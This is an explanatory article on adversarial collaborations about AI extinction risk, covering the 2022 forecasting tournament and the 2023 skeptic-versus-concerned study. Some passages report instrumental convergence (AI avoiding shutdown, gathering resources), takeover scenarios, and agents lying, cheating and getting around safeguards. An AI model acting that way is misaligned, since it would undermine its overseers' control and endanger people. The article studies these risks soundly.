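# Adversarial collaborations on AI risk: how skeptics and concerned experts named in advance what would change their minds

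## The method, and the 2022 tournament that led to its use on AI risk

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree but settle beforehand what evidence would count for each side. Psychologists developed the method for disputes about experiments. In 2023 researchers applied it to a question that no experiment can settle soon, which is how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Informed people's answers differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and debate has done little to bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the main attempt over eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people who thought the risk very low and 11 who thought it high. In 2022, researchers affiliated with the institute had run a much broader forecasting tournament with 169 participants.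 Argument did not bring the participants closer together as the researchers had expected, and this led to the design of the 2023 study.

### Origins and rules

The first explicit adversarial collaboration seems to date from 1988, according to *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), by the philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Markus Müller. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had each run experiments on the value of letting people help set their own goals, and their results differed sharply. Together with Edwin Locke, they then designed new experiments to settle the disagreement.

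Daniel Kahneman became the method's best-known champion. He thought the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder between scholars who disagree in print was an inefficient way to learn. In 2001 Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman published what they called an exercise in adversarial collaboration. It examined whether the conjunction effect, the tendency to judge two things together more probable than one of them alone, goes away when a problem is stated in frequencies ("how many people out of 100") instead of probabilities. In 2023 Kahneman and Mellers published another adversarial collaboration, with Matthew Killingsworth, on income and emotional well-being, subtitled "A conflict resolved". The method is now common in psychology, where at least one journal has a submission format for it. The largest collaboration under way tests rival theories of consciousness.

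Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who has spent much of his career scoring experts' predictions, is the link between the method and AI risk. In 2022 he, Cory Clark and two colleagues argued that adversarial collaborations would improve behavioral science, and the university has a project devoted to them. Tetlock also co-wrote the 2023 study's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), which refers readers to the Pennsylvania project and summarizes the rules. Each side must show that it can describe the other's view fairly. Then, before the data come in, both sides agree on what kinds of data would move each toward the other. A neutral umpire often enforces this.

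The demand for fair description is strict. In McQueen and Müller's procedure, a theory's critic must build the strongest version of it (a "steel man") and practice explaining and defending it, while the theory's advocate checks the result for mistakes. In another exercise, the ideological Turing test, a person argues the opponents' case and passes if a judge cannot tell them from someone who holds that view. Both exercises take time, but they weed out objections that rest on a misunderstanding.

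In an adversarial collaboration, unlike an ordinary crucial test, the disputants themselves agree in advance which outcomes would lower their confidence. When Arthur Eddington measured the bending of starlight in 1919, the result favored general relativity over the older theory of gravity, but the two sides had not first stated what each would accept. People disappointed by a result can easily decide that the test was unfair, and a written commitment makes that harder.

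### Success without conversion

Many disputes cannot be settled by an experiment, and people who have defended a position for years seldom give it up at the end of a joint project. Most adversarial collaborations would therefore fail if success only meant changing someone's mind.

McQueen and Müller propose a different measure of success. Their template has five steps. First, the two parties identify the theory's weak points and agree what would shift their views. Second, the critic builds the steel man. Third, the critic develops objections under the advocate's supervision. Fourth, the advocate answers them using the theory's existing resources. Fifth, the parties repeat the third and fourth steps until one of them concedes something. The critic may concede that the theory survives an objection as it stands, but only because of a new, non-obvious argument. Or the advocate may concede that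 the theory needs new concepts or a revision. Either concession counts as a publishable result. If the advocate can answer every objection with published material, the collaboration has not yet succeeded, because nobody has learned anything.

McQueen and Müller developed the template on their own disagreements. McQueen had worked out a proposal with David Chalmers that ties consciousness to the collapse of the quantum wave function, and Müller doubted that it could remain testable in practice. With Ian Durham as neutral mediator, they built the smallest case they could and found that the theory needed a surprising number of extra terms to work. Both can now see this drawback without having changed sides.

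The dispute over AI risk fits this template only in part. The two sides hold very different probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100, each backed by many arguments, whereas the template assumes a single theory with an advocate and a critic. Some of the evidence will also arrive well before 2100, since much about AI that was unknown in 2023 will be known by 2030. Still, the standard carries over quite well. A study that converts nobody may locate the disagreement more exactly than before, or find an observation that both sides accept as relevant. Someone must also concede a point that they would not have conceded at the start, which keeps the standard from becoming an excuse for failure.

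### Cruxes, conditional forecasts and resolution

Suppose a woman thinks a used car has a 40 percent chance of needing a major repair within a year, and her brother thinks the chance is 7 percent. They could look for a question whose answer would change at least one of their estimates, such as whether a mechanic will find rust in the frame. She gives rust a 50 percent chance, and would raise her repair estimate to 70 percent if the mechanic found it and lower it to 10 percent if not. He gives rust a 10 percent chance, and would go to 25 percent with it and 5 percent without. A clean frame would shrink the gap between their estimates from 33 percentage points to 5, while rust would widen it to 45.

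The mechanic's inspection is a crux: a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question. In the work on AI risk, the definition also weights the change by how likely each answer is. Proof that the car had once spent a week under water would send both siblings above 90 percent. But if each thinks the chance of this is one in a thousand, neither should expect to learn much by asking. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag, and note that people discussing AI risk often call it a "crux". They looked instead for questions that matter in expectation.

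The siblings' 70 and 10 percent, or 25 and 5, are conditional forecasts, that is, probabilities for one event on the assumption that another has happened or has failed to happen. Such forecasts have to fit together. If U is the larger event and C the crux, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

For the sister this gives 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40, her original figure. Someone whose numbers don't add up has made a mistake or hasn't really thought about one of the two cases. In the 2023 study, U was an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and participants estimated its probability assuming that some earlier event had happened by 2030.

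A forecasting question also needs a resolution, a formal decision on whether the answer is yes or no under its written criteria. For the car, the criteria would have to say which mechanic, by what date and how much rust. A question can stay open even when it seems to everyone that the event has happened, because the deadline is years away or because nobody has yet ruled on the wording. A resolution does not by itself show that anyone has changed their mind.

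A superforecaster is a generalist forecaster with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a large geopolitical forecasting competition. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute the win to training against common errors of judgment, work in teams and prediction markets, better ways of combining forecasts, and the placement of the most talented forecasters in elite teams. The members of these elite teams were the superforecasters, initially the top 2 percent of performers from the first year.

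Superforecasters have a good record, but it covers short periods. In one comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and most of the evidence on such forecasting concerns events no more than two years away. Rosenberg and colleagues say nobody knows how much accuracy declines over many decades. The track record therefore supports a superforecaster's view of the year 2100 only indirectly, and that view deserves attention because of the habits of mind behind it.

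### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the spring of 2022, Tetlock's research team sought participants through a notice titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The team promised to bring together superforecasters and specialists on threats to humanity in the coming century: AI, biological dangers, climate and nuclear war. The questions would cover periods of under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. Participants would also write explanations of their forecasts to persuade others.

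The tournament, renamed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes several stages of forecasting and discussion among 169 forecasters, including 80 experts, 32 of whom worked on AI. The participants forecast individually, then in teams, and later saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments.

The organizers could award prizes in 2026 for good forecasts about that year, but they could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters. On the long-range questions, the tournament therefore rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast, which the organizers call intersubjective accuracy. It also paid bonuses for persuasive written reasoning. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper on the design of such tournaments, argues for using intersubjective measures more broadly,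 to judge questions, explanations and policy ideas that have no objective score. However, a person can be very good at predicting the consensus even when the consensus is wrong. The organizers treated the measure as something to test, and it may be decades before anyone knows whether it tracks long-range accuracy.

For each danger, the tournament distinguished extinction from catastrophe. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. That is a far lower bar than the 2023 study's "existential catastrophe", so figures for the two are not directly comparable.

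The medians for all causes together come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the medians for AI come from Rosenberg and colleagues. In the AI rows, "experts" means only the AI experts.

| By 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
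| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters on every topic. The gap was smallest for nuclear war and largest for AI, where the AI experts' median was between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Individuals who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the gap may reflect different views of how fragile the world is in general.

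The superforecasters thought extinction from AI was unlikely, but they were not indifferent to it. When the organizers asked how participants would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing such risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters also more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI when they assumed that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Their low forecasts in 2022 therefore rested partly on doubt that such systems would come soon.

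The exact size of these small probabilities is not very reliable, though the ordering of the two groups is more so. In a separate survey of the general public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered the typical estimate of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly held settled views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it.

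### Little movement, and near-term agreement

Avital Morris, writing with the institute about its next steps, says the team had expected the forecasters to learn from one another through deliberation and end up with similar probabilities. But the forecasters disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that divided them most, including extinction from AI. Few of even the most active participants changed their minds, and offering money for persuading others made no visible difference.

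Yet over shorter spans the same people often agreed. Comparing the participants most and least worried about AI, Karger and colleagues found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. Where there was a difference it could be modest: superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. (Known outcomes now exist for 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes how the forecasts fared.)

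Agreement of this sort is awkward for anyone who hopes to find out early which side is right. Imagine a bystander who cannot decide between the worried view and the calm one. Under Bayes' rule, the bystander should react to an event E by multiplying the odds on the worried view by the ratio

P(E | worried view) / P(E | calm view).

If both views give E a 30 percent chance, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same whether or not E happens. Morris likewise concludes that if both sides expect the same world in 2030, we won't be able to tell then who is right about 2100.

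Two people who give an event the same chance may still respond to it differently, because each is uncertain and the event may bear on that uncertainty. The woman with the used car could learn a great deal from the mechanic even if her brother shared her forecast about the rust. A list of plain predictions won't reveal which events would be informative in this way, so researchers have to ask for conditional forecasts. The research team also wrote the tournament's questions, so it had to guess in advance what the participants would find informative.

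The journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offers a psychological explanation for the stalemate. Ideal Bayesian reasoners should have changed their views in response to the evidence, but real people tend to look for support for what they already think, especially when no result will prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's forecasts of AI risk would be.

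This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns only the more worried participants and doesn't explain why the superforecasters were just as hard to move. Someone who sincerely expects AI to remain manageable for some years and then become very dangerous would also give extreme long-range forecasts and ordinary short-range ones. The overestimate of others' views is harder to explain away, although people commonly project their own opinions onto others, and doing so does not show that the opinion is false.

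### Objections from readers and participants

Critics of the tournament had a simpler explanation, that perhaps the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in July 2023 that many participants had hardly come across the arguments about AI extinction before. He thought this might include some of the "AI experts", since a reader could not tell whether their expertise was in something like building robot arms. He also thought that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, would not be enough for even a smart person to absorb the case.

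Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but the discussion produced little after the first couple of weeks. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organizers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned ones and to look at more if they could. McCluskey would have dropped most of the questions to focus on a few core issues, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters saw recent progress as more of the hype that had disappointed people before, and McCluskey found no way to get them to look closer. The one clear success was with a participant who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand causes. McCluskey mentioned the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematics of causation, and the participant came to see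 the problem as solvable. Other participants probably had similar obstacles that never came up. McCluskey also admitted forgetting that smart people could see the advances as mostly hype, and therefore being unprepared to argue the point.

Damien Laird, another participant, blamed the comment threads, where replies arrive hours or days later. Laird had often changed views in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, and throughout the tournament wanted to set up calls to dig into people's assumptions. Another participant, commenting under the institute's announcement of the results, recalled that feedback usually took more than a week, by which time the details had faded from memory, and that other people's notes were hard to read and often seemed hastily written.

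Some readers made the opposite complaint about the experts, suspecting that they were the ones who needed more exposure to other views because they had spent too much time among people who shared their outlook. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is widespread, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. If these readers were right, closer contact between the two groups would still be the remedy, but it should lower the experts' estimates.

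Unlike the psychological account, these objections led to a prediction that the institute could check fairly quickly. If shallow engagement had kept the groups apart, people who focused on AI alone, talked live and studied each other's arguments at length should end up closer together. Morris sketched an exercise to test this. Each side would have to show that it understood an argument before rebutting it, and the other side would have to understand the rebuttal before answering. The participants would also agree in advance which shorter-range cruxes would change their judgment of the risk, and they, rather than the research team, would now have to find those questions.

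## The eight weeks of 2023: how the camps worked together and where they ended

The Forecasting Research Institute kept the 2023 study small so that the two camps could engage closely. Over the eight weeks, the percentage-point gap between their forecasts shrank by about a fifth, but much of that change had little to do with the discussion.

### Two hand-picked camps

The skeptics all came from the 2022 tournament. The institute looked for people who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent, and who had struck the research team or other participants as careful reasoners and good collaborators. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the institute wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid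 for the study, then looked among AI safety researchers and generalists at research groups such as Epoch and Rethink Priorities. Several of these people also had good public records on short-range forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues give every participant an alias, from Ash to Kim for the skeptics and from Pascal to Zoe for the concerned group.

Recruiting from the two ends of the range made the disagreement larger than it had been in 2022. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the study had "accentuated" it, since the two groups' starting medians differed by a factor of 250. The gap therefore doesn't show how divided informed people are in general. The skeptics were also hard to persuade, because they had already heard months of argument in the tournament and still thought extinction very unlikely. Most of them were generalist forecasters, while the concerned group consisted of people who worked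 on AI or knew the field well, so differences between the groups may reflect professional habits as much as opinions about AI.

Before the project, the skeptics read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material that the funder's staff recommended. Most also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, the British government's research funding agency. Only the skeptics had this extra preparation, so the study was a better test of Scott Alexander's suspicion that skeptics hadn't properly encountered the arguments for concern than of the opposite suspicion about experts who talk mostly to one another.

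Most of the discussion took place in writing, on a private online forum. Damien Laird had blamed the written format for the stalemate in 2022. Moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with a member of the other camp. The pair summarized each other's views and then looked for possible cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls, and a few pairs talked without a moderator. Each participant had three or four hours of live conversation in total.

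The institute asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The reading and question sessions explain part of the difference, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and written reasons. They were more likely to meet deadlines and answer email, which led Rosenberg and colleagues to wonder whether the camps differed in personality. Both camps spent much of their time proposing and forecasting near-term indicators that might bear on the larger question.

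### How far the forecasts moved

The participants forecast the ultimate question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the beginning and could revise their answers throughout.

| Group | Median at start | Range at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

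The most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned group were one percentage point apart at the start and less than half a point apart at the end. The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The skeptics' median rose slightly, while their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presented the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*, following the institute's 2024 report. Its subtitle, "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration", is more modest than the report's phrase "the potential and pitfalls", and it suits the results. The 2024 report is much longer and prints each participant's first and last forecast with the reason for any change, so readers can see what lay behind the medians.

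Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute three of the six reductions to how policymakers and the public reacted after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One participant went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because the public mood had changed and most of the field's leading figures had signed a statement on the danger. Another went from 25 to 20 percent because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21 to 18 percent after thinking harder about regulation, which the original estimate had left out. This case is less clear, because a conversation with a skeptic could easily have prompted the thought.

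The six reductions total 55 percentage points, and these three people account for 38 of them. The drop in the median depends even more heavily on the news. The median of 11 forecasts is the sixth-highest, and the same participant held that place at the start and at the end, going from 25 to 20 percent. If this person had not reacted to the public response, the concerned group's median would have stayed at 25 percent.

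The other three reductions had different causes. One participant went from 65 to 55 percent after the forum discussions and short forecasts drew attention to futures in which AI takes over but humans do not soon die out. The exchange did change this estimate, but the drop is hardly reassuring because the participant moved the probability from extinction to these other takeover scenarios. Another went from 22.9 to 17.5 percent after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than the participant had thought. The sixth, already the least worried of the group, went from 4 to 2.4 percent and gave no reason.

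Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one changed nothing. The largest increase in percentage points that reflected a change of view, from 0.4 to 1.1 percent, came from a participant who had begun to worry about the period when AI systems would be gaining control over people without yet being clearly superior, because a rising power and a declining one might then fight. The most worried skeptic first raised their forecast after discussing how AI systems might come to seek power, then lowered it, expecting regulation to slow the technology, and finished at 2 percent, lower than at the start.

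One skeptic raised a very low forecast for a more abstract reason. On a call, the skeptic estimated a chance of perhaps 50 percent that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upward. A forecast should equal the average of the forecasts a person expects to hold later, so someone who expects to move only upward should move up now. The skeptic therefore multiplied the number by ten, and later described "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes". Forecasts this small show that the forecaster thinks the event extremely unlikely, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

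Excluding the typing error, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, offers a rough comparison. About 34 percent of them reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". Small shifts are thus normal for the method, but these counts don't show how far people moved, in which direction or why. Scholars in these projects also usually have a new experiment to react to, whereas the participants in the 2023 study had mainly each other's arguments and the news.

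The study had no comparison group that made the same forecasts over the same two months without talking to the other side, so nobody can say how much the concerned group would have moved anyway, or whether the discussion kept some participants from changing their forecasts in response to the news. Each camp had 11 hand-picked people, so replacing one or two could also have changed the medians noticeably. The failure to converge is a more reliable result than the exact numbers, because the two groups remained more than a hundredfold apart.

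### Whether the two sides understood each other

In a survey at the end of the project, participants gave what they considered the three best arguments on each side. The research team then compared the arguments each camp gave for its own side with those the other camp gave for that side.

The two versions of the case for low risk were largely the same. Both included the points that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, that the worry rests on theory with little observation behind it, and that people would probably manage to control a dangerous AI. In the case for high risk, both camps mentioned the speed of recent progress, the poor fit of historical base rates, the commercial pressure to be careless, the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend), and instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis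 that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. One skeptic, Blake, answered in character, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" toward the idea.

A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study pointed out that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's case omits the first claim on that group's own list. The claim is that survival would require many things to go right, several of them unlikely. The skeptics' version gives more space to a precautionary argument the concerned group hardly used, which is that people should take great care over extreme dangers even when they are improbable. That argument can justify spending money on a 1 percent risk, but unlike the omitted claim,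 it is not a reason to raise the estimate from 1 percent to 20.

The concerned group's summary also had a gap, with no heading for the skeptics' claim that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough. Two concerned participants, Quentin and Zoe, did credit the skeptics with pointing out how long it takes to work a new technology into the economy.

The test was also easier than an ideological Turing test, because the research team made the comparison and knew who had written what. In the survey, participants gave their opinion of the other group in general, but were not asked whether it had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied. Some participants added that their opponents had misunderstood them or had the facts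 wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarize, which may take longer to reach. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger answered this kind of objection by asking whether anyone thought that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, and said there was no evidence that it would. That is fair, but nobody has tried it, so there is no evidence against it either. The 2024 report calls its evidence against the misunderstanding explanation "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the survey makes it unlikely that the skeptics had simply never taken in the case for concern, but it can't rule out a subtler failure to see what makes that case convincing to its supporters.

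### The next thousand years

A participant suggested a further survey on a wider range of outcomes, and it turned up an unexpected agreement. The questions covered a cluster of bad outcomes from AI. Besides extinction, whether by accident, by human misuse or by an AI's intention, the cluster included a fall of the human population to less than half its 2023 level. It also included a world where people rate their lives below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10 because of AI. (For comparison, the median country in 2020 to 2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.)

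| At least one of the bad outcomes occurs | Concerned (median) | Skeptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100 gives totals of 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics. Adding the rows for the separate periods would put the skeptics at nearly 40 percent too, because medians from different people need not add up. The totals are close either way, but the concerned group expects almost all of the danger in this century, while the skeptics spread it over the whole millennium.

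Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, took this to mean that the skeptics weren't confident things would go well and only thought trouble would take longer to arrive. This is partly right, but the groups also had different kinds of trouble in mind. For the period before 2100, the skeptics' medians add up to about 0.06 percent for the three routes to extinction and 6.5 percent for the two outcomes in which people survive but live badly. The concerned group's sums are 15.5 and 3 percent. For later centuries, participants forecast only the cluster as a whole, so the skeptics may have been thinking of miserable or shrunken societies there too. The similar totals show that both camps take harm from AI seriously, but not that both expect extinction and disagree only about when.

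Disagreement over whether a handful of people would survive a disaster does not explain the gap between the camps' forecasts for this century. The institute also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32 percent and the skeptics' was 1 percent, much closer than their medians for existential catastrophe but still far apart.

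Both camps thought it very likely that by 2100 someone would develop "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The median probability was 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent in the concerned group. But they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never". Some participants did not think this would necessarily be bad.

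The skeptics had several reasons for putting centuries between the two events. The last 5 percent of tasks might include important ones that still needed people, as had happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag well behind, since physical skills that come easily to humans have proved hard for machines. Developers might run out of useful training data. And people might decide not to use a powerful system widely, or find it too expensive. The skeptics put a 20.4 percent chance on powerful AI existing by 2100 but staying largely undeployed, compared with 4 percent in the concerned group. They could therefore expect AI to keep improving and still think its abilities would turn into power slowly.

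Even so, several skeptics found their own estimates alarming. Gus said that for the skeptics "a 1% risk is a high risk". Blake thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity as they would to a 25 percent chance. People who differ this much about probability may still agree about what to do, but the study was not designed to measure agreement on policy.

### Motives and speed

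The camps disagreed partly about what goals an advanced AI would have. The skeptics thought it could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek extinction at 15 percent and suspected that some other skeptics would find this high. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their kitchens but have never tried to exterminate every cockroach on Earth, most of which live nowhere near a house. Others argued that violence and deception have drawbacks, so a clever agent would often find an easier way, and that systems trained on human data would probably pick up human values.

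The concerned participants replied that extinction doesn't require hatred. Teshi compared the risk to the way humans have shaped the Earth's surface to suit themselves far more than to suit other mammals. Riley thought that an AI misaligned enough to kill 60 percent of humanity would probably not care about sparing the rest, and would have reasons to kill them too, such as taking over resources and removing a threat. Stella doubted that safe, limited systems would help much. Someone would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, Stella argued, and systems that were safe only because they could do little would be unable to stop it.

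This dispute is hard to settle because each side relies on an analogy that fits only in part. Cockroaches survive largely because they are hard to exterminate and seldom in the way, but a superintelligent AI might have better tools and larger building projects than humans do. Humans have also left many other mammal species alive, so the comparison with mammals supports a loss of control more directly than total extinction. The participant who went from 65 to 55 percent had distinguished between these two outcomes in much the same way.

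The camps also argued about how suddenly AI might improve once it could do AI research. Kim, a skeptic, observed that many technologies help to produce more of themselves without causing explosive growth. Books made it easier to write books, and trucks carried truck parts. Kim added that AI companies were not short of very clever people, since the world has millions of them and the companies employed only a few hundred. If an artificial researcher cost about as much as a human one, its arrival need not speed up progress.

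Xander, from the concerned group, thought the analogy failed because the number of people inventing things has been the main limit on economic growth. An AI that can do research adds to that number, unlike a truck, and a company can build a data center far faster than parents can raise a generation of scientists. Xander agreed that the companies had no simple shortage of smart people, but said that finding, persuading and training talented people took years and a lot of money. Kim had already conceded that cheaper artificial researchers would be "a different story". By this point the two had narrowed their disagreement to the relative cost of human and artificial researchers and how easily a company can expand its staff. McQueen and Müller would count this sort of progress as a success, although it is not visible in the medians.

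### Theory, precedent and the burden of proof

Many of these exchanges reflected a disagreement about what makes a good argument. The concerned group was more willing to trust a theory with several logical steps, while the skeptics preferred to start from how often comparable things had happened. According to Teshi, skeptics multiply the chances of each thing that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while people in the concerned group multiply the chances of each thing that would have to go right for humanity to survive.

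An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose there are four safeguards, and each has a 30 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. If a catastrophe happens only when all four fail, its probability is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.8 percent.

If a single failure is enough, the probability is

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 76 percent.

So two people could agree about every safeguard and still differ almost a hundredfold on the result. Studying each safeguard further would not help them much. They would have to work out how the failures combine, and whether people would have time to repair one safeguard before the next one failed.

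Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on flourishing beside something much cleverer than themselves. Blake listed past alarms that had come to little, including the population bomb, Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug, but admitted that it was too early to judge the alarm about nuclear war. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that vanished from most continents after humans arrived. Neither list settles much, since a doomed species would also have a long record of false alarms, and no earlier extinction involved a species that built its own successor.

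Rosenberg and colleagues treat these habits of thought as a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement objected that this remains unproven until someone checks whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If its members trust them only on AI, the reader argued, this might be special pleading. Another reader suggested, more charitably, that people who expect the future to break with the past need longer arguments because they have to explain why it will, while people who expect continuity can point to the record. A third accepted this explanation but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever people's reasons for making them. Participants answered questions only about AI, so the study's results can't show which of these readings is right.

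A later analysis of public debates, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025), offers some indirect evidence. It used a group of language models to extract the chains of reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Across 1,943 conclusions, the pessimistic ones rested on an average of 5.85 premises and the optimistic ones on 5.47. This fits the idea that pessimists feel obliged to explain more, but the difference is small and covers all the topics in the interviews. Within a topic, optimists and pessimists used much the same mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, so their styles of reasoning were evidently not very different.

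Koçak and colleagues also compared 9,182 pairs of opposed arguments about existential risk from different speakers and found that in 82 percent the conclusions truly contradicted each other. The disagreements were mostly about forecasts and causes, and seldom about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology in similar terms, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. The same questions divided the camps of 2023. Koçak and colleagues suggest that their method can show an outsider much of what the adversarial collaboration took months to learn about where the two sides disagree.

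It does so at far lower cost, but the map is incomplete. Podcast guests do not give conditional forecasts or say which events would change their minds. Three quarters of the conclusions also depended on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. The scheme has no category for how much a person trusts theory compared with precedent. A disagreement of that kind would probably be classified as one about causes or forecasts, so the finding is compatible with a difference in worldview but cannot confirm it.

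In *Science and speculation* (May 2026), the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, who is worried about extinction, expressed some sympathy for a 2024 essay in the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* arguing that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. In Cotra's view, science, like a court, excludes some good evidence so that people with different starting assumptions can agree on what remains. This slows agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach a consensus. Cotra considers arguments about superintelligence speculative in the same sense, but thinks they may still be correct.

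This separates two questions that the participants of 2023 often treated as one: what a person should believe after weighing everything, including long theoretical arguments, and what evidence a society should demand before it acts. A member of the concerned group could consistently put the risk at 20 percent and still want solid experiments before society acts. Cotra sees a serious danger in demanding such experiments, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in a randomized trial that early 2025 AI tools seemed to slow programmers down. When it tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment failed because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI.

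Even so, Cotra thinks a consensus could form in time. People once debated whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and everyone now knows the answers. There are also thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. The essay gives no measurements of whether such examples have changed skeptics' minds, so this is one writer's judgment. But it fits what the skeptics said in 2023, that demonstrations would persuade them even though theory had not. If they were right, the two camps could come to agree about the danger while still disagreeing about how far to trust a long argument.

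## How the short-term indicators were chosen and scored

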